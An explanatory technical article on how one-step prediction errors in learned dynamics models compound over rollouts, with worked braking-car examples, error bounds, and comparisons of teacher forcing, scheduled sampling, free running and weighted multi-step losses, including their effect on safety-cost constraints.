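# Multi-step training of dynamics models: compounding prediction error and its effect on safety constraints

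## How small prediction errors grow and hide unsafe outcomes

A dynamics model is a function, learned from data, that predicts how a system's state changes when something acts on it. Engineers and reinforcement-learning researchers use these models to plan by comparing the predicted results of candidate actions before acting in the world. This saves time and wear, and avoids real-world trials of actions that could hurt someone. But a plan is only as good as the predictions it relies on, and predictions get worse further into the future because each one builds on the one before. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) still lists compounding prediction errors among the field's open challenges.

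For a car approaching a barrier, the **state** is the car's position and speed, and an **action** is how hard the brakes press during the next tenth of a second. A **policy** maps states to actions, and the **dynamics** determine the next state from the current state and action. A **cost** is a number that penalizes unsafe events, here 1 for touching the barrier and 0 otherwise. The **cost budget** is the largest total cost allowed. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formal version, the constrained Markov decision process, in which a policy is feasible if its expected total cost stays at or below a threshold.

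That definition limits the average cost, so a policy that crashes in one run out of twenty has an expected cost of 0.05 and meets a budget of 0.1. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that meeting the budget does not make each executed action safe. The cost must also stay within budget under the true dynamics, which are unknown in the formulation of *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so the planner can only check the cost under the learned dynamics.

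### A car that stops in the model

The simplest learned model is a **one-step model**, f̂, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Training usually minimises a **one-step loss**, the average squared distance between f̂(s, a) and the state that actually followed, over many recorded transitions. To look further ahead, the planner repeatedly feeds the predicted state back in as the next input. The resulting sequence of states is a **rollout**, and the number of steps in it is its **horizon**.

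Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 26 m from the barrier, and full braking decelerates it at 7.5 m/s², but the model has learned 8 m/s². The model predicts that the car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop, so it stops a metre short of the barrier. It actually needs 26.7 m and hits the barrier at about 3.2 m/s. The plan has a predicted cost of 0 and a real cost of 1.

Over a single step of a tenth of a second, this model is wrong by 0.05 m/s in speed and 2.5 mm in position. These errors are too small to worry anyone inspecting the one-step loss. But the speed error grows with every step and keeps adding to the position error. After 25 steps, when the model predicts that the car has stopped, its predicted position is 1.56 m from where the real car would be if nothing stood in its way, which is 625 times the one-step position error.

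The failure comes mostly from optimisation, not bad luck, because the planner favours plans that the model's errors make look better than they are. A planner that minimises travel time will brake as late as the model allows, which is 26 m out in this example. Braking one step sooner, at 28 m, would have left the real car 1.3 m to spare. If the model had underestimated the brakes instead, the planner would have braked early and lost a fraction of a second.

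Most practical planners reduce the problem by replanning. In **model predictive control** (MPC), the planner computes several steps, executes the first action, measures the new state and plans again, so earlier prediction errors do not accumulate in the starting state. Replanning helps less when a mistake is hard to undo. If the car replans every tenth of a second, the model first predicts a collision one second after braking begins, when the brakes are already fully on.

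### The error recursion

How fast can the error grow in general? Let s(h) be the true state after h steps, ŝ(h) the predicted one, and e(h) the distance between them. Both sequences start from the same state and use the same actions, so e(0) = 0. Write f for the true dynamics, and add and subtract the model's prediction from the true state:

ŝ(h+1) − s(h+1) = [f̂(ŝ(h), a) − f̂(s(h), a)] + [f̂(s(h), a) − f(s(h), a)]

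In the first bracket the model receives two different inputs, the predicted state and the true one. Suppose its outputs are never more than L times as far apart as its inputs; mathematicians call such an L a Lipschitz constant. The second bracket is the model's one-step error at a true state. Suppose that never exceeds ε. The triangle inequality then gives

e(h+1) ≤ L·e(h) + ε

and applying this repeatedly from e(0) = 0 gives

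e(H) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)),

which equals ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1), or simply Hε when L = 1. *ATLAS* (2026) proves the result in exactly this form. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved it for random dynamics, measuring error by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. They also showed that the bound is tight for linear deterministic systems, so no cleverer argument will improve it across the board.

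With a one-step error of ε = 0.01, the bound comes to this:

| Steps ahead | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

At ten steps the values in the three columns are still similar, but at fifty they differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In the right-hand column, where L = 1.1, halving the one-step error ε delays the point at which the bound reaches 11.6 by only about seven steps. Lowering L from 1.1 to 1.05, with ε unchanged, reduces the fifty-step bound from 11.6 to 2.1.

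### What L says about the system

L measures how much a small difference grows or shrinks. A cup of coffee cools towards room temperature whatever its current temperature, so an error in estimating it shrinks over time, and L is below 1. For a pole balanced on a fingertip, a slight error in the estimated angle soon becomes a large one, so L is above 1. At L = 1, old errors stay the same size and new ones add to them.

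In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tested how prediction error grows in simulated linear systems whose eigenvalues they could set. (Disturbances in a linear system eventually die out when every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size.) In stable systems, the error soon levelled off. As the eigenvalues approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the error diverged too fast to plot. More random noise in the system lowered accuracy but did not make rollouts diverge faster. Raising the number of state variables from 3 to 81 made no notable difference to error growth, so long as the dynamics stayed comparable. They conclude that the system matters more than the design of the model.

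Their experiments also show how much the recursion can overestimate the error. L is the worst-case growth factor for a difference over a single step, but a stable system can stretch some differences for a step or two before shrinking them. For the braking car, L is about 1.05 because a difference in speed turns into a difference in position. After 25 steps, the bound is 2.4 and the actual error is 2.0 (combining metres and metres per second in one number), so the bound is fairly close in this case.

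Prediction errors in two parts of a state can grow when each part affects the other, even if the errors in each part would shrink on their own. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, study models that predict both the nodes of a network and the links between them. As an illustration of their formula, if node errors and link errors are each multiplied by 0.9 per step, but a fifth of each is also added to the other, the combined error grows by a factor of 1.1 per step.

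### Two causes of compounding

*A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why rollouts go wrong. First, an error at one step propagates through all later calls to the model. Second, the model is trained on true states, but during a rollout it soon receives its own predicted states as input, and these may resemble nothing in the data.

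The car example illustrates the mismatch. Real brakes bring a car to rest and hold it there, so no training record shows a braking car with negative speed. A model that has learned to subtract 0.8 m/s per step will predict, one step after the predicted stop, that the car is rolling backwards away from the barrier. There is no way to know what it will predict next from such a state.

The mismatch also enters the recursion, by making either L or ε larger than the training loss would suggest. In the original split, ε measures the model's error at true states only, but L describes the model, and the one-step loss does not constrain the model away from the data. Asadi and colleagues note that one can also split the error by comparing model and system at the *predicted* state. L then describes the true system, and ε must include the model's error at states absent from the training data. The distinction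 between propagation and mismatch matters for the choice of remedy, since training on predicted states addresses the mismatch but can do little about a system that really is unstable.

### Jiang's objection

Not everyone accepts that compounding is a natural weakness of learned models. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, observes that standard theory predicts nothing like the explosion in the right-hand column. The relevant result, the simulation lemma, bounds the error in a policy's *value*: its expected total reward, with a reward t steps away discounted by γ^t for some γ below 1. The lemma applies equally to costs. It says that

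|true value − predicted value| ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) × (average one-step error),

where V_max is the largest possible value and 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the horizon. As a share of V_max, then, the error grows linearly with the horizon, and Jiang calls this the best one can hope for in general.

L drops out because the lemma measures one-step error in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the model is within 0.01 of the truth by this measure, one can picture its next state as *exactly* right 99 times in 100. The chance of at least one error in 50 steps is then at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, however strongly the system amplifies small differences, because 99 times in 100 there is no difference to amplify. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind, capped at 1 because it bounds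 a probability. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that even the linear rate in the usual versions of the lemma is loose, and derives a tight bound in which value error grows less than proportionally with the error in the transitions.

The linear bound is therefore useful if the total-variation error is small, but Jiang points out that common training methods do not make it small. Researchers often train a deterministic model on squared error, and any two deterministic predictions that differ have a total-variation distance of 1, the maximum. For example, the braking model predicts a speed of 19.20 m/s after one step, when the true speed is 19.25 m/s. The squared error is very small, but the total-variation distance is 1, so the bound gives no useful limit on the error from the first step onward.

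*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) includes a lemma about maximum-likelihood training of models that output probabilities. For a finite set of candidate models, the average squared total-variation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data. With a million candidates and a 5 percent chance of failure, about 336,000 transitions are enough to bring the typical error down to 0.01. Results like this assume that one of the candidates is the true system, and the data must also cover the states that the policy will visit.

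For evidence, Jiang cites Talvitie's 2017 finding that learned models of raw pixels easily generate illegal configurations, images that the real system could never produce. A model with small total-variation error would generate real observations most of the time. (The same note contains a counterexample to training on rewards several open-loop steps ahead.)

According to Jiang, squared error suffices when V̂(s), the policy's value from state s *in the learned model*, is smooth, meaning that |V̂(s) − V̂(s′)| ≤ K·‖s − s′‖ for some constant K. A small distance between predicted and true next states then guarantees a small error in value. The standard example is linear control with quadratic costs.

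The objection diagnoses the problem correctly, but it is less reassuring than it first seems because K depends on the dynamics. If the model magnifies small differences at every step, two nearby states can have very different futures and therefore very different values, so K can still grow with L. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence explicit. Its bound on value error requires γL(1 + L_π) < 1, where L_π measures how sharply the policy reacts to changes in the state. Even if the system shrinks errors, with L = 0.9, a policy with L_π = 0.2 breaks this condition at γ = 0.99. The bound held in all 525 tests where the condition was met, but the median bound was 29 times too large on one benchmark and 286 times too large on the other.

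Safety costs are often discontinuous. If a car stops a centimetre short of a barrier, the cost is 0, but if it travels a centimetre further, it hits the barrier and the cost is 1.

### Measuring long-horizon error

The usual test uses recorded trajectories that played no part in training. For each horizon h, Benechehab and colleagues take every stretch of h steps in the test data, start the model at the true first state, feed it the recorded actions, and compare its final prediction with the recorded state. They report, averaged over the state variables,

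R²(h) = 1 − (mean squared error at horizon h) / (variance of the true states at horizon h).

An R²(h) of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average state, and a negative score means they are worse than that. Averaging R²(h) over all horizons up to H gives a single score. Lambert and colleagues instead plot the squared error at each step, after rescaling every state variable to a common range.

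It is useful to plot error over the full range of prediction horizons, because the ranking of models can change as the horizon grows. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several world models and found that one, MoSim, had relatively low error over short horizons and exponential growth after that, while the error of three others changed much less with the horizon. A flat curve doesn't prove that a model is good, though, since Lambert and colleagues found that error mostly levels off once the predictions are already useless for control.

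Tests on recorded actions may not show how accurate a model is during planning. A planner searches for actions that look good in the model, and those may lead to situations very different from any in the test set. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes planners that settle on shortcuts that exist only in the model's internal representation, even when the model's one-step predictions are accurate.

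### From a state error to a hidden cost

A model with a high R² can still lead to a crash. Suppose the positions of the cars in a test set have a standard deviation of 10 m after 25 steps, and the model's prediction for each car is off by 1.56 m. Its R² for position is 0.98, but the error is still large enough for a car relying on the model to hit the barrier.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an exact formula for the gap between real and predicted cost. For each state the real system visits, the formula adds the error in the current step's cost and the effect of the next-state error on the cost the model expects from then on. In the car example, the braking model assigns the right cost to touching the barrier, so the whole gap comes from next-state errors. For the first nine steps, the model forecasts a safe stop from both the car's real state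 and the state it had predicted, so these errors add nothing to the gap. On the tenth step, the real car is just far enough ahead of the prediction that the model forecasts a collision from the real state instead of a stop. This step produces the entire gap of 1, but its error in position and speed is the same as on every other step, which is why R² misses the gap.

The same thing can happen to a separate safety check if it relies on the same model. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that prediction errors can make a safety filter, a component meant to override dangerous actions, overconfident in unsafe regions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes from earlier work on model-based safe learning that satisfying a cost condition inside a model does not prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly. The car's plan, for example, passed the planner's check by a margin of one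 metre.

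## Training on true states or on the model's own predictions

The obvious way to fix the mismatch between true and predicted inputs is to run the model on its own predictions during training too. But the recorded states may then no longer be the correct targets, and the calculation used to update the model can become unstable.

### Three steps of braking, trained two ways

Under **teacher forcing**, every input during training is a recorded state. Under **free running**, only the first input is a recorded state, and each later input is the model's previous prediction. Both methods compare each prediction with the next recorded state. For the car, which really loses 0.75 m/s per step while the model subtracts 0.80, the first three steps look like this (speeds in m/s):

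| Step | Recorded next speed | Teacher forcing: input → prediction | Error | Free running: input → prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.25 | 20.00 → 19.20 | 0.05 | 20.00 → 19.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 18.50 | 19.25 → 18.45 | 0.05 | 19.20 → 18.40 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 17.75 | 18.50 → 17.70 | 0.05 | 18.40 → 17.60 | 0.15 |

Training adjusts a model's parameters using the **gradient**, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The braking model has one parameter, the amount it subtracts per step. A small change in this parameter moves every prediction by the same amount under teacher forcing, but under free running it moves the third prediction three times as far, because the model has applied the parameter three times by then. The derivative of the summed squared error is 0.3 under teacher forcing and 1.4 under free running.

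A halfway option is to run the model freely but treat each predicted input as a fixed number, as if it came from the data. This is called **stopping the gradient**. The larger errors still count, but the derivative leaves out the parameter's effect on later inputs and is 0.6.

All three derivatives move the parameter towards 0.75, where every error is zero, so in this example the choice affects only the speed of learning. It matters more when the system is random or when no parameter setting fits the data.

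For a model without memory, teacher forcing amounts to training on the one-step loss. The steps do not depend on each other, so a computer can process them all at once. A recurrent network, however, carries a **hidden state**, a vector summarising its past inputs, from one step to the next. Teacher forcing usually gives such a network the true observations but does not replace its hidden state, so gradients still flow back through earlier steps.

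Some papers use the term "teacher forcing" more loosely. Benechehab and colleagues apply it to methods that add predicted states to the training data, which is close to the opposite of its original meaning. They distinguish these methods, which treat the predicted states as fixed data, from their own multi-step loss, which passes gradients through the repeated calls to the model.

### Scheduled sampling and Huszár's objection

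The best-known compromise between the two modes came from work on language. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) trained networks that produce a sentence one token (a word or symbol) at a time. Before each prediction, they gave the network the true previous token with probability ε, and otherwise a token it had generated itself. They started with ε at 1 and lowered it during training, because an untrained network generates mostly noise. They did not pass gradients through the generated tokens.

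On image captioning, scheduled sampling raised CIDEr, a score for overlap with human captions, from 89.5 to 92.1, and the method helped win a major captioning contest in 2015. Using generated tokens throughout training lowered the score to 49.7. Bengio and colleagues also tried replacing true tokens with uniformly random ones, which scored 90.9. Random corruption alone therefore produced more than half of the gain in CIDEr, but less than a quarter of the gain in BLEU-4, another measure.

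The weakness of the method is its targets. Once the network has generated a different word from the recorded one, the next recorded word may no longer be a sensible continuation, but the loss still treats it as the right answer. The same thing happens in the third row of the braking table. From 18.40 m/s a real car would slow to 17.65, but the recorded target is 17.75, which implies weaker brakes than the car has. (Hallucinated replay deliberately builds its training pairs from such predicted states.)

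Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling can favour a wrong model even with unlimited data. Take sequences of just two symbols, x₁ and x₂, with true distribution P and model distribution Q. With probability ε the model predicts x₂ from the true x₁. Otherwise it predicts x₂ from an x₁ that it drew itself. That draw has no connection with the recorded pair, so the target is in effect a random x₂ from the data. The full objective is

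D = KL[P(x₁) ‖ Q(x₁)] + ε · E_{z∼P} KL[P(x₂|z) ‖ Q(x₂|z)] + (1 − ε) · E_{z∼Q} KL[P(x₂) ‖ Q(x₂|z)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero only when they are equal. E is an average over values z of the first symbol, drawn from the data or from the model. The last term is zero when the model's prediction of x₂ ignores x₁. As ε falls to 0, the best model therefore becomes Q = P(x₁)P(x₂), which matches the frequency of each symbol but not the dependence between them. For values of ε between 0 and 1, the best model lies between this one and the true distribution.

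Suppose a model predicts how other cars pass an obstacle. In the data, half pass on the left and half on the right, and a car that starts on one side stays there. With ε near 0, the optimal model picks a side at random again at the second step, so half of its predicted cars switch sides and go through the obstacle. With ε = ½, a quarter do.

This argument depends on the next state being partly random. If the current state and action fully determine the next state, and the model can represent the dynamics exactly, a perfect model's predictions match the recorded states, so the targets are correct. The problem returns if the next state also depends on unobserved causes, such as another driver's intentions. Huszár guessed that scheduled sampling did so well in practice because training had stopped before reaching the flawed optimum.

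Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, avoided the bad targets by never comparing a free-running sequence with a particular recorded one. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell from the first network's hidden states and outputs whether it was running freely or under teacher forcing. The first network learned to predict the data under teacher forcing and to make the two modes hard for the discriminator to tell apart. In a voice-synthesis test, the average distance between hidden states in the two modes fell from 22.8 to 16.4. The gain in accuracy was small. On text, the method reduced the bits needed to encode each character from 1.50 to 1.48 but took three times as long to train, and on whole words it made no difference.

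### Passing the gradient back or stopping it

Free running can be done with or without passing gradients through the predicted states. Passing them takes more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of every step until it works backwards through the rollout. It also makes training less stable. At each step backwards, the gradient is multiplied by the model's sensitivity to its input, whose largest value is the constant L from the error recursion, so gradients can grow by the same factor per step as prediction errors. With L = 1.1, a small change in the first predicted state can cause a change up to 1.1⁴⁹ (about 107) times as large in the fiftieth.

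Stopping the gradient avoids both problems but leaves out part of the derivative. List, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this omission in *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics*. They compared one-step training, free running with stopped gradients, and free running with full gradients on several simulated systems, mostly fluid flows. Free running uses more recorded states per update, so on one system they gave one-step training larger batches to compensate, but this did not improve its results.

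When the network made the whole prediction by itself, free running with stopped gradients lowered the error by 41 percent on average compared with one-step training, and full gradients lowered it by a further 30 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from exposing the network to its own predictions. For small networks, stopped gradients gave the best results.

List and colleagues also trained networks to correct the output of a crude conventional simulator. Compared with one-step training, stopped gradients reduced the error by 33 percent and full gradients by "another 15%", or 48 percent in total. Elsewhere they report a 92 percent improvement from full gradients, which is consistent with these figures if it means that the one-step error is 92 percent larger, since 1/0.52 is 1.92. Adding the simulator mattered far more than the choice of gradient. Even with stopped gradients, it made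 predictions 13.3 times as accurate on average with the same network. For the braking car, the equivalent would be to start from a textbook braking formula and learn only its errors.

Both kinds of free running fail when training rollouts are too long. List and colleagues tested them on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic system in which small differences grow by about 8 percent per step. With stopped gradients, the error exploded when training rollouts were longer than 6 steps. With full gradients, training stayed stable until 18 steps.

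The two methods differ in how many terms of the gradient they keep. The full derivative of an m-step rollout has m(m + 1)/2 terms, one for each pair of a prediction error and a model call at or before that step. Stopping the gradient keeps only m of them. For a 6-step rollout, it keeps 6 of 21 terms and drops the longest chains of derivatives, which are the largest terms in a chaotic system. The full gradient includes these chains, but they grow with the length of the rollout until they dominate the gradient.

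List and colleagues also recommend starting with single steps and then moving to longer rollouts, because an untrained network can be far more unstable than the system it is learning. Their best results came from combining this schedule with full gradients. A popular shortcut, running the model for a step before applying any loss or gradient, helped only slightly, and only without the schedule. None of these tests involved choosing actions, so they measure prediction and don't directly test planning.

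### Keeping gradients under control in chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially fast even though they stay within a bounded region. A model that reproduces chaos must have the same property, so its gradients must eventually explode too, as Mikhaeil and colleagues proved in 2022. No network design can remove this problem, so the fix has to come from the training method.

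Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, revived an idea from 1992. Instead of choosing between the model's own hidden state z and a state z̄ inferred from the data, they feed the model a blend of the two:

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αz̄.

Setting α = 0 gives free running, while at α = 1 the data replace the state completely and no gradient passes from one step to the next. For values in between, each step back multiplies the gradient by 1 − α, which counteracts the growth caused by chaos. Setting α = 1 − 1/L, with L as in the error recursion, keeps the gradient bounded for sequences of any length. For L = 1.1, this means moving each state about 9 percent of the way towards the data.

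Hess and colleagues found α values based on the worst case too cautious in practice. They instead estimated typical growth along the recorded data, started training at α = 1, and gradually reduced the forcing.

On a recording of brain activity from 64 electrodes, generalized teacher forcing matched the long-run distribution of states better than sparse teacher forcing, an older method that resets the state only at intervals, but its short-term predictions were worse. Its score for mismatch between the real and modelled distributions was 2.1, against 14 for the older method, while its squared error after 20 steps was 0.55, against 0.25. On heart recordings, generalized teacher forcing did better on both measures. A planner braking for a barrier relies on a prediction of where the car will be in 25 steps, so the squared error is usually the more relevant measure for safety.

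Later researchers have kept using the method. *Double projection for reconstructing dynamical systems* (2025) treats it as the state of the art for deterministic systems, with α tuned between 0 and 0.5. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) points out that forcing changes the dynamics during training. The optimiser fits a system that is repeatedly corrected with data, but the planner will run the model without corrections.

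### What recent world models do

Many current models for robots predict in a **latent space**. An encoder compresses each camera image into a vector z, and the model F predicts the next vector from the current one and the action. The usual compromise is to add a teacher-forcing loss and a rollout loss. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives the general form for a sequence of T images:

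L = γ_tf · L_tf + γ_roll · L_roll

L_tf = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ_{k=1}^{T−1} ‖ẑ_{k+1} − z_{k+1}‖₁

L_roll = Σ_{j=2}^{T−1} ‖F(a_{1:j}; z₁) − z_{j+1}‖₁

In L_tf, each prediction ẑ_{k+1} uses only true latent vectors as input. In L_roll, F starts from z₁ and then takes its own predictions as input as it steps through the actions a₁ to a_j. The sum starts at j = 2 because L_tf already covers the first step. The bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. As written, L_tf is an average and L_roll is a sum, so with equal weights and 16 images, each rollout error counts 15 times as much as each teacher-forced one.

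There is no standard choice of weights for the teacher-forcing and rollout losses. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* weights them equally (γ_tf = γ_roll = 1) for a robot arm, drops the rollout loss for a block-pushing task, and drops the teacher-forcing loss for mazes. These three set-ups follow earlier models with different architectures and data, so we can't tell which weights are best by comparing their success rates. The robot-arm model comes from *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which adds a two-step rollout loss to the teacher-forcing loss without weighting either. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) still trains only on single steps, with an extra term to stop all the latent vectors from becoming identical, and then plans with rollouts of several steps.

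*Beyond a single latent space* (2026) directly tests the effect of rollout length. Its planner reached the goal in 32 percent of trials with one-step training rollouts, 69 percent with five-step rollouts, and 37 percent with ten-step rollouts. Each figure is an average over three planning seeds, without error bars, so the exact values are uncertain, but the rise and fall are large. The rollout-trained model also retained physical quantities, such as the block's position, better than the one-step model at every horizon tested. The results favour moderate rollouts with less weight on later steps.

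*Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) compares the two methods on walking robots and robot arms. During training, its recurrent network receives 32 recorded steps and then predicts the next 8 (0.16 seconds at 50 steps per second) from its own outputs, with gradients passing through all 8. This gave clearly lower long-horizon error than training the same network with teacher forcing, which uses recorded states as inputs throughout.

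Longer training rollouts improved accuracy further but slowed training, because the steps have to be calculated one after another. Eight steps was a compromise between accuracy and training speed. A longer recorded history also helped, up to a point.

Li and colleagues also report lower errors for their network than for several other architectures, but they trained those with teacher forcing, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of training method. When they trained one of these, a recurrent state-space model, with free running, it did about as well as their own network. This suggests that the training method explains much of the advantage. Transformers ran into the memory limits of the graphics processor.

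The model was good enough to train a walking policy on imagined rollouts of 100 steps, compared with the 8 used to train the model itself. The policy worked on a real four-legged robot and a real humanoid without further training. It followed speed commands as well as a policy trained in a conventional simulator, with an average reward of 0.90 for both.

When Li and colleagues let the policy and the model keep learning together from new experience, the policy often exploited small errors in the model and became overconfident, which led to collisions more than 20 times on average during learning. They used a simulated robot for this stage because such failures could have damaged a real one.

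## Losses summed over several prediction steps

Li and colleagues used a **multi-step loss** in the eight-step training for their walking robots. The model predicts a few steps ahead, using each prediction as input for the next, and the loss adds up the errors from all the steps. The person training the model chooses how many steps to include and how much weight to give each one. These choices affect both prediction error and the quality of the resulting plans, and a choice that improves one can worsen the other.

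### The weighted loss

Benechehab and colleagues write the loss over h steps as

L = Σ_{j=1}^{h} α_j · ‖ŝ(t+j) − s(t+j)‖², with α₁ + … + α_h = 1,

where s(t+j) is the recorded state and ŝ(t+j) is the prediction after applying the model j times, starting from s(t) and using the recorded actions. With h = 1 this is the ordinary one-step loss. One training update goes like this:

1. Take h + 1 consecutive recorded states and the actions between them, and give the model the first state.
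2. Predict the next state and add its squared error, times α_j, to the total.
3. Feed the prediction back in as the next input, and repeat until step h.
4. Adjust the parameters using the gradient of the total, which passes back through all h calls to the model.

With equal weights, the later steps dominate the loss. The braking car's speed error after j steps is 0.05j m/s, so its squared error grows as j². In a ten-step loss, the last three steps make up 64 percent of the total and the first step 0.3 percent. This does no harm for the car, because the correct value of a single parameter makes every term zero. But when no parameter values fit all the steps, training will reduce accuracy on the early steps to improve it on the later ones.

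Benechehab and colleagues therefore use exponential weights,

α_j = β^j / (β + β² + … + β^h).

A β below 1 favours early steps, β = 1 gives equal weights, and a β above 1 favours late steps. If the squared error doubles with each step, β = ½ makes every term equally large. (The constant printed in the paper belongs to a sum that starts at j = 0, so the printed weights add up to less than 1. For a fixed β this only rescales the loss.)

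Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-timestep models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried other ways to weight the loss terms before choosing exponential decay. When the model learned the loss weights during training, it put most of the weight on the first step, where the error is smallest. Dividing each term by its current size did no better than exponential decay. *Beyond a single latent space* also uses decaying weights, with separate decay rates for its fast and slow models because their errors grow at different speeds.

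### What a second step adds when measurements are noisy

In a noise-free system with a correct model class, single transitions contain all the information needed to learn the dynamics. Benechehab and colleagues show how noise changes this in a simple linear system, s(t+1) = θ·s(t), with θ between −1 and 1. The model must estimate θ from the exact starting state s and later states measured with random noise of standard deviation σ.

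Fitting the first step alone gives

θ̂ = o(t+1)/s = θ + ε₁/s, with variance σ²/s²,

where o is the sensor reading and ε its noise. Fitting the second step alone gives, for positive θ,

θ̂ = √(o(t+2)/s) = √(θ² + ε₂/s) ≈ θ + ε₂/(2θs), with variance of about σ²/(4θ²s²).

For θ = 0.78, the value in their example, the second variance is 41 percent of the first. The second-step prediction applies θ twice, so a small change in θ moves it 2θ = 1.56 times as far as it moves the first-step prediction. The same sensor noise therefore causes a smaller error in the estimate of θ.

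The advantage disappears when |θ| is below one half. At θ = 0.4, the two-step estimate has 56 percent more variance than the one-step estimate. The approximation also holds only when the noise is small compared with the state. The square root biases the two-step estimate downward by about σ²/(8θ³s²). At θ = 0.78, if the noise is a tenth of the state, this bias is 0.003, compared with a standard deviation of 0.064. If the noise is half the state, about one reading in nine is negative and has no real square root.

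Giving the two steps equal weight uses both readings and, by the same approximation, reduces the variance to σ²/((1 + 4θ²)s²), or 29 percent of the one-step figure. In simulations, Benechehab and colleagues found that this estimate had lower variance than the one-step estimate and no significant bias. They also checked that the gain did not come only from having twice as many readings. Measuring the first step twice and averaging only halves the variance. Adding the second transition to the one-step training data also reduces the variance, but introduces bias because the input to that transition is itself a noisy reading.

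Fitting step h alone gives an estimate of θ with a variance of about σ²/(h²θ^(2h−2)s²). For θ = 0.78, this is lowest at h = 4, where it is 28 percent of the one-step variance. It rises to 88 percent at h = 10 and exceeds the one-step variance at h = 11. The state shrinks towards zero while the noise stays the same size, so late readings contain little information about θ.

Putting too much weight on the second step also makes the loss harder to minimise. Squaring removes the sign of θ, so −0.78 fits the second step as well as 0.78 does. When the first step has less than about a quarter of the weight, the loss has a second local minimum at a negative θ, where training can get stuck.

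### Prediction error on eight datasets

Benechehab and colleagues then trained neural networks on eight datasets from three simulated systems: Cartpole (a cart that must swing up and balance a pole), Swimmer (a jointed snake in fluid) and Halfcheetah (a two-legged runner). They added sensor noise of 0 to 5 percent of each variable's range and used loss horizons of 2, 3, 4 and 10 steps. For each horizon they tried ten values of β, from 0.1 to 20, and kept the one with the best R² averaged over prediction horizons of up to 50 steps.

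With noise, the multi-step loss clearly improved this score on most of the datasets. On five of them, including all three from Cartpole, the benefit grew with the noise. The scores below come from a second set of results, averaged over 100 steps:

| Dataset | Noise | One-step loss | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, random actions | 0 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
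| Cartpole, random actions | 2% | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Cartpole, mixed replay | 0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Cartpole, mixed replay | 1% | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Halfcheetah, medium policy | 2% | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The last row is the main exception. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that training on this dataset got stuck in a poor solution, which fits the very large standard deviation (0.24) of the two-step result.

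The best weights favoured the early steps. For the ten-step loss, the best β averaged about 0.5 at every noise level, which puts half the weight on the first step and 88 percent on the first three. The weighted average step was between 2.1 and 2.7, compared with 5.5 for equal weights. Benechehab and colleagues conclude that the later terms act as a regulariser, a mild correction to the one-step loss. They also report that the best β rises with noise, but for the ten-step loss it rises only slightly, from 0.46 without noise to 0.51 at 5 percent noise.

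*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a replication of *Robotic World Model*, found a much larger effect at longer horizons. After 368 steps, the error of a teacher-forced model was 5.9 times that of a model trained on its own rollouts, and the rollout-trained model had the lower error in all ten episodes. On two held-out episodes, the teacher-forced model did worse at this horizon than predicting the average training state, so the ratio compares a usable model with one that was useless at that range. At one step, the teacher-forced model was more accurate.

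### Small gains in return

To test whether better predictions led to better behaviour, Benechehab and colleagues trained policies on 100-step rollouts from the Cartpole mixed-replay models. When each policy ran on the Cartpole simulator itself, a planner refined its actions by looking 20 steps ahead. They counted a return above 800 as success.

Without noise, the one-step model already led to a return of nearly 700. Loss horizons of 2 and 4 gave slightly higher returns, but a horizon of 10 did not, although it had the best prediction score. Equal weights did about as well as tuned ones at horizons 2 and 4. At horizon 10, equal weights gave a higher return than the weights tuned for prediction, but it was still below the one-step baseline.

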